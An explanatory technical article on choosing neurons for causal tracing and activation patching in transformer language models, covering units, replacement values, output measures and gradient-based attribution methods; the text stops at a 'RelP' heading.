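# Choosing neurons for causal tracing in transformers, and which layers they come from

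## Neurons, counterfactual runs and causal tracing

Causal tracing is a family of experiments for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one or more of the numbers it computes along the way, lets the computation continue, and measures how the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the replaced numbers mattered for that prompt. The method is also called activation patching or interchange intervention.

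The replaced part can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single neuron. A model has a few dozen layers, so a researcher can try them all, but it has tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Trying each neuron is slow and trying every combination is impossible, so anyone who works with single neurons needs a way to choose which ones to replace.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for a later word can include information from an earlier one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-step neural network) then processes the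 vector at each position separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it on. If $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the vector at one position after layer $i$, and $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP, then

$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}.$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a change made in layer 3 can affect the model's output directly, by remaining in the sum until the end, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

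The MLP itself has three steps. An up-projection multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix and produces a longer vector. A nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each entry of that longer vector separately, typically pushing negative values to zero or close to it. A down-projection multiplies the result by a second matrix and brings it back to the width of the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{n}^{(i)} = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\,\gamma\big(\mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)}\big)\right), \qquad \mathbf{m}^{(i)} = W_{\text{down}}^{(i)}\,\mathbf{n}^{(i)}.$$

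Here $\gamma$ rescales the input to a standard size. (Llama, Gemma and other recent models use a gated version, with two up-projections whose results multiply each other entry by entry. The down-projection works as before.)

Papers on causal tracing use "neuron" for entries of either vector in this formula. An entry of $\mathbf{n}$, taken after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection, is an MLP activation neuron, or simply a neuron. An entry of $\mathbf{m}$, taken after the down-projection, is an MLP output coordinate. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) favour the activations, which gave them much smaller sets. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the output coordinates and call them neurons.

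Replacing an activation neuron is a different experiment from replacing an output coordinate. Changing one activation neuron by $\Delta$ adds $\Delta$ times one column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the residual stream. The column's direction is fixed in training, and adding it generally changes every entry of the stream a little. Changing an output coordinate changes exactly one entry of the stream at that layer, and that entry is already a mixture of contributions from all the layer's neurons.

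The counts differ as well. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) gives the dimensions of the GPT-2 architecture in its smallest size as 12 layers, a stream width of 768 and an MLP width of 3,072, and the larger GPT-2 models keep the same ratio of four to one. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) tabulates the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying out:

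| Model | Layers | MLP output coordinates | MLP activation neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 24,576 | 98,304 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 59,904 | 239,616 |
| Llama 8B | 32 | 131,072 | 458,752 |

So a claim that some behaviour depends on "1% of the neurons" in GPT-2 medium could mean about 250 neurons or about 980. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each position in the text, which makes the totals larger. By that count, Gemma 2 2B has about 2.4 million candidates on a ten-token prompt.

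### One causal trace

The standard example comes from Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, who studied gender bias. Their prompt is "The nurse said that", and they look at how likely the model is to continue with "he" or with "she". The changed prompt is "The man said that". A trace of one neuron goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that". In the worked example of Vig and colleagues it gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the odds of "he" against "she" are about 0.14.
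2. Run the model on "The man said that" and store the value of every neuron. This is the counterfactual run. The probabilities are now 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", which makes the odds about 13.1.
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, but when the computation reaches the chosen neuron at the word "nurse", overwrite its value with the one it had at the word "man". Leave everything else alone. Later layers recompute their values from the altered stream, and attention can carry the change forward to the final word, where the model makes its prediction.
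4. Read the odds of "he" against "she" once more and compare them with the 0.14 from the first run.

The third step makes sense only if the two prompts line up, so Vig and colleagues kept only professions that the model treats as a single token. This way, "nurse" and "man" occupy the same position.

They express the change as a proportion. If $y$ is the odds before the replacement and $y'$ the odds after it, the effect is $y'/y - 1$. An effect of 0 means the odds did not change, and an effect of 1 means they doubled. Swapping the whole prompt gives $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. Changing one neuron has a far smaller effect. Yan and colleagues, using the same kind of measure on the same set of profession prompts, report that the single most effective output coordinate in GPT-2 medium has an average effect of 0.023. An effect of that size would raise the odds in the nurse example from 0.14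 to roughly 0.143.

Patching replaces a neuron's value with its value from the counterfactual run, and the resulting change in the output is the single-neuron effect. Ablation doesn't need a second prompt, because it replaces the value with zero or with the neuron's mean over a dataset. Patching values from the "man" prompt into the run on the "nurse" prompt isolates what the neuron contributes to the difference between those prompts. A neuron that takes the same value in both will show no effect, even if the output depends heavily on it. Ablation would detect that neuron, along with many others that aren't specific to gender.

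### Where the method came from

Vig and colleagues took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In their example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. Part of the drug's effect is therefore direct, and part comes through the aspirin (the mediator). In a language model, the edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug and a neuron to the aspirin, which is why they call the single-neuron effect an indirect effect. Unlike a doctor, who can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug, a researcher can run the same sentence through the same model under any number of interventions. Vig and colleagues applied the method to several sizes of GPT-2, using 2,873 prompts built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, and patched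 both single neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention). Their neurons were entries of a layer's whole representation of the profession word, so they belong to neither column of the table above. In GPT-2 small, patching about 4% of these neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and most of that 4% were in the embedding and the first layer. A shorter version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference the same year.

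Two years later Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the method to factual recall and named it causal tracing. They ran it in the opposite direction. Given a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject, then restored one internal state at a time to its value from the undamaged run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the best single state recovered 8.7 of them. The abstract uses the term "neuron activations", but Meng and colleagues restored whole vectors, either the full state at one layer and position or the contributions of MLP or attention layers. They concluded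 that MLPs in the middle layers are mainly responsible for recall, and edited facts there. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still uses the procedure to choose a band of layers to edit, in Gemma 2 2B. It may not be the right tool for that choice, however. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that work after Meng and colleagues' paper found that edits do not necessarily work best in the places patching identifies.

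### Measuring a set of neurons

Single-neuron effects are measured one neuron at a time, so researchers who have chosen a few hundred neurons need a separate check of whether those neurons together account for the behaviour. There are two standard ways to do this. Researchers test faithfulness by ablating everything except the chosen set and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. They test completeness by ablating the chosen set and leaving everything else intact.

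Both need a numerical measure of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues use subject-verb agreement: after "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measure $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one, averaged over a dataset. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ for its value after ablating every candidate neuron, $m(C)$ for its value after ablating everything outside the chosen set $C$, and $m(\overline{C})$ for its value after ablating $C$ alone. Then

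$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A model may still favour one of the verbs when all its candidate neurons are ablated, and the subtraction keeps that preference from being attributed to the chosen neurons.

Suppose the intact model favours the correct verb by 4.0 logits and the fully ablated one by 0.5. If keeping only the chosen set gives 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. If removing the set leaves 1.2, its completeness is 0.7/3.5, or 0.2. A perfect set scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Despite the name, a lower completeness score means a more complete set, because removing a set that contains everything relevant should reduce the preference to its fully ablated level.

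A set of neurons can have high faithfulness but poor completeness. Suppose a model has two separate groups of neurons, either of which can get the verb right on its own. Keeping only the first group preserves the behaviour, so its faithfulness is high, but this test doesn't reveal the second group. Removing the first group also preserves the behaviour because the second group remains, so the first group's completeness is poor.

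### Why the neurons have to be chosen

Finding the neurons with the largest effects exactly requires patching every neuron in turn. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the compute needed for such a sweep grows in proportion to the number of components. This is manageable for whole layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt has 480 states to restore. Yan and colleagues timed the equivalent sweep over output coordinates on one graphics card, using the profession prompts. It took 2.97 hours for GPT-2 small and 17.37 hours for GPT-2 medium. They left out results for larger models because they limited each run to two days.

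Those 17.37 hours work out at about 2.5 seconds for each of the 24,576 coordinates, which is quick given that each one requires a pass over 2,873 prompts. At the same speed, a sweep over the 239,616 activation neurons of Gemma 2 2B would take a week. The actual time would be considerably longer, because Gemma is several times the size of GPT-2 medium and each pass would take longer. A week of computing is inconvenient but possible, at least for one behaviour in one small model.

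Sets are another matter. GPT-2 medium has about 302 million pairs of output coordinates, and at 2.5 seconds each, testing them all would take some 24 years. Yan and colleagues work out how the number of possible sets grows in general. With $N$ candidates and sets of at most $S$ members, the number of sets is

$$C_N(S) = \sum_{c=1}^{S} \binom{N}{c}.$$

If $S$ stays fixed while models get larger, this grows like $N^S$, which is polynomial. But researchers usually choose a share of the model, such as 5%, and not a fixed number of neurons. When $S = \alpha N$ for a share $\alpha$ below one half, the count grows like

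$$\frac{2^{N H_2(\alpha)}}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad H_2(\alpha) = -\alpha \log_2 \alpha - (1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha),$$

which is exponential in the size of the model. At 5% of GPT-2 medium, or 1,228 output coordinates, the number of possible sets has more than 2,100 digits.

This number would not matter if effects added up, because the best set of 1,228 would be the coordinates with the largest single effects, and one 17-hour sweep would find them. But effects do not add up, at least on the odds measure. When Vig and colleagues summed the separate effects of all the neurons in GPT-2 medium, they got 3.5, and when they patched all the neurons at once, they got 116.0. Some of that gap probably comes from the measure, because changes in odds multiply. A hundred neurons that each raise the odds by 1% together raise them by about 170%, even if none of them interact. Such compounding would not change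 the ranking, so the top 1,228 would still be the best choice. But if some neurons matter only when others change with them, a sweep over single neurons will miss them, however exact it is.

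## Choosing the neuron, the replacement value and the output measure

Any method for choosing neurons scores each one and keeps those with the highest scores. The scores depend on earlier decisions about which entries to count as neurons, what value to substitute for a neuron's own, whether to count each neuron once or once per word, and how to measure the output. Researchers who decide differently can select very different sets of neurons for the same behaviour in the same model.

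### Activation neurons, output coordinates and autoencoder features

Arora and colleagues compared the possible units on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four groups of prompts. One contains simple prompts like "The parents". In another, a phrase separates the subject from the verb, so after "The secretary near the cars" the model has to match the verb to "secretary", not "cars". The other two involve relative clauses. Each prompt has a counterfactual partner in which the relevant noun switches between singular and plural. For each group, they chose units using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 held-out pairs. They scored the units with integrated gradients, which estimates the effect of a replacement without carrying it out. They then measured faithfulness and completeness for increasingly large sets of units.

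The sets of activation neurons needed were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. Llama 3.1 8B has 3.5 activation neurons for every output coordinate, so as a share of all candidates, the activation neuron sets were about 350 times smaller.

Their hypothesised explanation is that the activations form a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages meaningful quantities to line up with individual entries. The nonlinearity does this for the activations because it acts on each entry separately. Output coordinates have no equivalent. If we rotated the residual stream, so that every entry became a mixture of the old ones, and adjusted all the matrices that read from it or write to it to compensate, the model would produce the same text, apart from some details of normalisation, but every output coordinate would have a new value. There is therefore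 little reason to expect training to store anything in one particular coordinate. We can't compensate for a rotation of the activations in the same way, because applying the nonlinearity to a rotated vector gives a different result.

Suppose one activation neuron signals that the subject is plural. Its column of the down-projection spreads the signal over the layer's 4,096 output coordinates, so a researcher who traces output coordinates needs a large share of them to recover that neuron's effect. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found a wider spread of scores and more outliers among activation neurons than among the other units, so the top few account for more of the total. But part of the factor of 100 may come from the scoring method, since switching to RelP, another gradient method, improved the results for output coordinates too. The evidence also comes from one type of grammatical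 task, although the result held in Gemma 2 2B, again with a factor of about 100, and in Gemma 2 9B.

Many researchers who want small units use neither kind of neuron, because they expect a model's concepts to be spread across many neurons. They train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses one of the model's vectors as a combination of features. It has many more features than the vector has entries, but only a few are active at a time. The autoencoders in the Llama comparison had eight features for every entry of the stream, or 32,768 per layer. With integrated gradients, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller sets than activation neurons. With RelP this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. On Gemma 2 2B, Arora and colleagues also tried autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and the size made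 little difference.

An autoencoder also reconstructs the model's vector only approximately. The usual evaluation, which Arora and colleagues followed, treats the reconstruction error as one more unit that the chosen set may include, but that unit is hard to interpret. Using neurons introduces no reconstruction error and requires no extra training, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the autoencoder, at least for subject-verb agreement.

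### What to put in the neuron's place

Suppose a neuron has the value 3.0 on the original prompt, 2.6 on the counterfactual prompt and 2.8 on average over a dataset. Patching changes it by 0.4, mean ablation by 0.2 and zero ablation by 3.0. If the output responds in proportion, this neuron looks 7.5 times as important under zero ablation as under patching. Under the same assumption, any neuron whose value stays well above zero and varies little will likewise look much more important under zero ablation.

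The counterfactual value tests whether the neuron matters for the difference between two prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines what a researcher finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark and its location, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt finds the parts that register the language.

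Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that patching results can depend heavily on which words in the prompt are changed. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Patching found at most one of these heads when Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

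Counterfactual patching can also run in two directions. A researcher can copy values from the counterfactual run into the original run to see what breaks the behaviour, or copy values from the original run into the counterfactual run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, and show that they can identify different neurons. If neuron C switches on only when neurons A and B are both on, breaking A alone switches C off, so noising finds A. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still off, so denoising misses it. If instead either A or B is enough to switch C on, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. A sweep over single neurons can therefore miss neurons that substitute for each other when noising, and neurons that need each other when denoising.

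Real models do contain components that stand in for an ablated one, but they seem to compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70% from *The Hydra Effect* (2023). At that rate, a component's measured effect would be about 30% of its true size, which might still be large enough to notice.

Setting a neuron to zero tests whether its output matters at all, including any part that is the same for every prompt. However, zero is an arbitrary replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out before repeating its main experiments with means. If later layers have only ever received values near 3 from a neuron, a zero may disrupt them in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. Zero is probably a more natural value for activation neurons than for most components, since the nonlinearity pushes many of them close to zero anyway, but this doesn't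 apply to neurons that are always on.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two kinds of ablation on attention heads and whole MLPs, and found that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain performance. This is probably because zeroing an irrelevant component disturbs relevant ones in later layers.

Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the dataset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage because it separates a specific task from general grammar processing. Arora and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their 200 neurons with every other neuron held at its mean over a dataset. The 200 neurons therefore carry nearly all the information that distinguishes singular prompts from plural ones, but the model still relies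 on the constant contribution of the rest.

A mean can also be an unnatural value. If a neuron is at 0 for singular subjects and at 4 for plural ones, its mean is 2, which it never takes. Resampling avoids this by repeatedly substituting values the neuron has on other prompts and averaging the effects. *The Hydra Effect* calls this probably the most principled option, because every substituted value occurs naturally. The two methods can give different results. If later layers respond only to values above 3, substituting the mean on a singular prompt has no effect, while resampling has an effect about half the time.

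For their factual prompts, Yan and colleagues create the counterfactual run with random noise, as Meng and colleagues did. Noise requires no second prompt, but it gives the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. Zhang and Nanda tested whether noise disrupts the three name-copying heads. On normal prompts, these heads give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved normally and attended to "John". But when they added noise to the second "John", the attention split almost evenly, with 0.26 going to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name-copying heads' attention recovered the full logit difference after the word swap, but only about half of it after noise.

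On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, peak effects were two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps, and the clear peak that Meng and colleagues reported in the middle layers mostly disappeared with word swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word swaps gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the results from noise are illusory, but they recommend swapping words wherever a suitable second prompt exists. Results from noise also depend on its strength. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

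Most text has no counterfactual prompt that differs from it in one word. Arora and colleagues tested this case by hiding the counterfactual prompts during selection. They used each neuron's full value instead of the difference between its two values, which amounts to comparing the neuron with zero. They kept the same output measure, so they still had to know which two verbs to compare. Activation neurons again gave much smaller sets than output coordinates, whether the final test used mean or zero ablation.

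Comparing with zero also caused a problem in another experiment by Arora and colleagues, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". They again had no counterfactual prompts, and 12 neurons appeared in the results for every dataset, at many positions in the text. These neurons are always active, and the researchers removed them by hand. Counterfactual values would probably have made this unnecessary, because a neuron that is always active should change little between two similar prompts.

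The replacement value can also be a learned constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside models, starts from a component's mean over the dataset and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model predicts text as well as possible with the constant in place. The result is used as the counterfactual value for every prompt. This tests how much the model's performance drops without the component's information when the substitute is as harmless as possible. It requires an extra round of training before selection can start.

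### Counting a neuron once or at every word

Arora and colleagues count a neuron once per position, whereas Yan and colleagues count an output coordinate once, however long the prompt is. This affects both the size of the set and how its members are ranked.

"The secretaries near the cars" occupies six positions, including the marker that opens every text. Counting each neuron separately at each position gives Llama 3.1 8B about 2.75 million candidates, so a set of 500 is 0.018% of the total. Counting each neuron only once leaves 458,752 candidates, and the same set is up to 0.11% of them. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the set look six times as selective.

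In a paired comparison, patching at a position before the changed word has no effect. Information in these models moves only forward through the text, so the two runs are identical at those positions. Here this excludes the marker and the first "The", leaving four positions where patching can have an effect.

The same neuron can also appear in a set more than once. For this type of sentence, Arora and colleagues list their top-scoring neurons by position, so the 100 entries include only 91 different neurons. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, which responds to plural subjects in English, appears three times, with scores of 0.151 at "secretaries", 0.037 at "near" and 0.091 at "cars". Its highest score ranks fifteenth. Adding the three gives 0.279, which would rank third if the scores of other repeated neurons were also added. Adding scores across positions therefore favors neurons with moderate effects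 at several words over neurons that matter at only one.

Counting a neuron separately at each position makes sense only if each position plays the same role in every prompt, which is true of sentences built from a template but not of ordinary text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) handles prompts of different lengths by using a separate constant at each position up to the length of the shortest prompt and one shared constant for all later positions. For longer and more varied text, counting each neuron once is simpler, but it cannot distinguish a neuron's role at the subject from its role at the verb.

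### Logit difference, probability or odds

The output measure decides how much credit each neuron gets. The three common measures all start from the same logits. If $\ell_{\text{he}}$ and $\ell_{\text{she}}$ are the logits of the two words, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})} = e^{\,\ell_{\text{he}} - \ell_{\text{she}}}.$$

So if a replacement adds $\Delta$ to the logit difference, it multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta}$. Vig and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both measure the effect as the odds ratio minus 1, which here is $e^{\Delta} - 1$.

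The table shows the effect of replacing two neurons that don't interact, measured on each scale. Replacing either one adds 1 to the logit difference, so replacing both adds exactly 2. The numbers are calculated rather than taken from an experiment, and the probability rows assume that the model chooses between only two words.

| Measure | Each neuron alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
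| Logit difference | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Odds ratio minus 1 | 1.72 | 3.44 | 6.39 |
| Probability, starting from 50% | 23.1 points | 46.2 points | 38.1 points |
| Probability, starting from 1.8% | 2.9 points | 5.9 points | 10.1 points |

The apparent interaction between the two neurons comes from the scale used to measure the output, not from the neurons themselves. On the odds scale, the pair's joint effect appears to be almost twice the sum of the separate effects. On the probability scale, the neurons seem to weaken or strengthen each other's effects, depending on the model's starting probability.

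For odds, the spurious interaction has a simple formula. If two independent neurons add $a$ and $b$ to the logit difference, their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by

$$(e^{a+b}-1)-(e^{a}-1)-(e^{b}-1) = (e^{a}-1)(e^{b}-1).$$

The excess is positive when both neurons push in the same direction and negative when they push in opposite directions. Yan and colleagues use the left-hand side of this equation as evidence that components interact. They calculate it for pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, and find both positive and negative values. Independent components would also produce both. The test may still have detected real interactions, but showing that would require comparing logit differences.

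The same correction shrinks the gap that Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, where the separate effects of all the neurons summed to 3.5 and the joint effect was 116.0. An odds effect of 116.0 corresponds to a change of about 4.8 in the logit difference, while the separate effects, converted one by one, sum to at most 3.5. The joint effect is then roughly 1.4 times the sum of the separate effects, instead of 33 times. The conversion is rough because both figures are averages over many prompts, but it suggests that compounding accounts for most of the gap.

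Averaging effects on the odds scale can also change how neurons rank. Suppose one neuron adds 0.5 to the logit difference on each of ten prompts, while another adds 3 on one prompt and nothing on the other nine. The first has the larger average effect on the logit difference, 0.5 against 0.3, but the second has the larger average effect on the odds scale, 1.91 against 0.65. Ranking by average odds therefore favours neurons with extreme effects on a few prompts. The averages can also be very large. Yan and colleagues report an average of 68 million for one set of at most 5% of the output coordinates in GPT-2 medium, which is compatible with an average change in the logit difference of no more than 18.

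Probability is bounded, so it can't grow without limit in this way, but the same change in a logit can shift it by different amounts depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on names, the counterfactual run gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no replacement could lower it by more than that. As a result, they missed one of two attention heads known to oppose the right answer, but found both when they used the logit difference.

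The choice of output measure also changes how much different word pieces seem to matter. For factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching MLP layers at the last word piece of the subject with the effect at its middle pieces. The last piece had 4.33 times the effect when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

Both pairs of researchers prefer the logit difference. Apart from the final normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so direct contributions add up. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both words' logits equally, such as a neuron that makes any pronoun more likely. The measure can still mislead when a researcher patches the counterfactual run to restore the right word. That run usually favours the wrong word strongly, so a replacement that only damages the model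 makes the wrong word less likely, which looks like a partial recovery of the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several measures for each experiment, since one run of the model is enough for all of them.

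## Scoring every neuron with gradients

Once a researcher has chosen the unit, the replacement value and the output measure, the effect of each neuron is defined, but measuring it takes one run of the model per neuron. Gradient methods estimate all these effects together from a handful of runs. The estimates can be badly wrong, and most of the newer methods modify the simplest one, attribution patching, to reduce its errors.

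### Attribution patching

Fix the prompt and think of the output measure $m$ as a function of one neuron's value $v$, with every later layer recomputed whenever $v$ changes. The neuron has the value $v(x)$ on the original prompt and $v(x')$ on the counterfactual one, so patching it lowers the measure by

$$E = m\big(v(x)\big) - m\big(v(x')\big).$$

With this sign, a positive effect means that the neuron's original value supports the original answer. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve of $m$ with its tangent at $v(x)$:

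$$m\big(v(x')\big) \approx m\big(v(x)\big) + \big(v(x') - v(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \approx \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

The last expression is the attribution score. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on the original prompt and 2.6 on the counterfactual, and the slope of the logit difference with respect to that activation is 0.5, the neuron's score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

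The neuron's two values come from one ordinary run on each prompt. The slopes come from backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients in training. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to turn the slopes at one layer into the slopes at the layer before. Suppose it has reached the residual stream just after some layer and has the gradient $\mathbf{g}$, which gives the change in the measure per unit change in each entry of the stream. Raising activation neuron $j$ adds a multiple of its down-projection column $\mathbf{w}_j$ to the stream, so

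$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial n_j} = \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{g}.$$

One matrix multiplication gives this slope for all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B at one position, and backpropagation passes through each layer only once, so a single backward pass can score every neuron. Patching all 2.75 million candidates in Arora and colleagues' six-position sentences would take about 825 million runs for 300 prompt pairs, while attribution patching takes 600 forward passes and 300 backward passes.

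*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper with the same first author, traces the formula to a 2017 method called input times gradient, which interpretability researchers later rediscovered and renamed.

### Where the tangent fails

A tangent is accurate only near the point where it touches the curve. Suppose a neuron's value $v$ is 0 on the counterfactual prompt and 2 on the original, and the output measure is $\min(v, 1)$. Patching the neuron from 2 to 0 lowers the measure from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the measure is flat above 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the score is 2 × 0 = 0, which ranks the neuron with those that do nothing. Taking the gradient at the counterfactual value instead gives a slope of 1 and a score of 2, twice the true effect.

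Attention produces curves of this kind because it uses a function called the softmax to convert the positions' scores into weights that sum to 1. If one of two positions has a score 4.6 higher than the other, it receives 99% of the attention. Closing that gap would lower its weight to 50%, a change of 0.49. The tangent predicts a change of only about 0.045, because a weight close to 1 barely responds to small changes in the score. For a neuron responsible for the gap, the gradient would therefore capture less than a tenth of its effect through this attention weight.

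These errors can be large enough to make the scores useless. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) compared attribution scores with actual patching effects on the name-completion task from the previous section ("When John and Mary went to the office..."). For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006. Scores for single neurons should be more accurate, because replacing one neuron disturbs the model much less than replacing the output of an MLP, and the tangent is a better approximation for smaller changes. Benchmark results later in this section support that.

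### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients takes the slope at many points between the two values and averages. For an activation with $\Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$, the score is

$$\text{IG}(v) = \Delta v \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v(x') + \alpha \Delta v} d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\Delta v}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v^{(i)}},$$

where $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(n)}$ are points spaced evenly along the way. If only this neuron moves, the integral equals the true effect exactly, and the only error comes from using a finite number of points.

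In the example, sampling at the middle of each of ten steps gives the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. The slope is 1 at the first five points and 0 at the last five, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. Arora and colleagues sample at the end of each step instead, which gives 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. One of those points is the corner at 1.0, where the slope is undefined, so the score is 0.8 or 1.0 depending on whether the software uses a slope of 0 or 1 there.

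As written, the formula moves one neuron at a time, which would take ten runs per neuron, more than patching needs. Ten backward passes can score every neuron only if many neurons move together, and then the score no longer estimates the single-neuron effect. Suppose the output measure is the product of two neurons, $ab$, and both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching either one alone takes the product from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. When both move together from 0 to 1, the slope for each neuron is the other's current value, which averages 0.5, so each gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the joint effect, which is half the sum of the single-neuron effects.

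Researchers also differ on whether to move the activations themselves or the word vectors at the input from one prompt to the other. The second version lets the activations change in response, then multiplies each neuron's average slope by its total change. This is a shortcut for a stricter calculation called conductance, which multiplies the slope at each step by the neuron's change during that step. The shortcut would fail for a neuron that rises and then falls back to its starting value, since its total change is zero. But *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al.) found that the two methods agree closely in practice, which suggests that few components behave like this.

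Expected gradients, a variant that uses less compute, takes the slope at one random point on the path for each prompt pair. The estimate from a single pair is poor, but over a few hundred pairs the random points cover the whole path. A researcher who only needs average scores over a dataset can therefore get much the same information from one backward pass per pair.

### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. This was an influential early use of the method to choose neurons. For each fact, they wrote several differently worded prompts with the answer left blank. On each prompt, they scored every MLP activation neuron by raising it from zero to its actual value and integrating the gradient of the correct answer's probability. They kept the neurons that scored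 above a fixed share of the highest score, then discarded any that did not recur across most of the prompts, to remove neurons that responded to one particular wording. This left a handful of neurons per fact. Setting those neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their values made it more likely.

In 2024, Niu and colleagues showed that the same editing methods could also change grammatical behaviour, and argued from a broader set of tests that such neurons do not adequately explain how a model expresses facts. They argued that MLP weights store complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge. This is mainly an objection to the interpretation, because neurons can have a real effect on the answer "Dublin" without being where the model stores the capital of Ireland.

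The selection procedure compares neurons with zero, which favours those that are always active, and checking for recurrence across prompts would not remove them. More recently, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that few selected neurons recur from one example of a task to the next. But its examples contain different questions, while Dai and colleagues reworded the same fact, so their recurring neurons could still be genuine. The paper also warns that editing a weight matrix to change one fact may affect other behaviours that rely on it.

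### RelP

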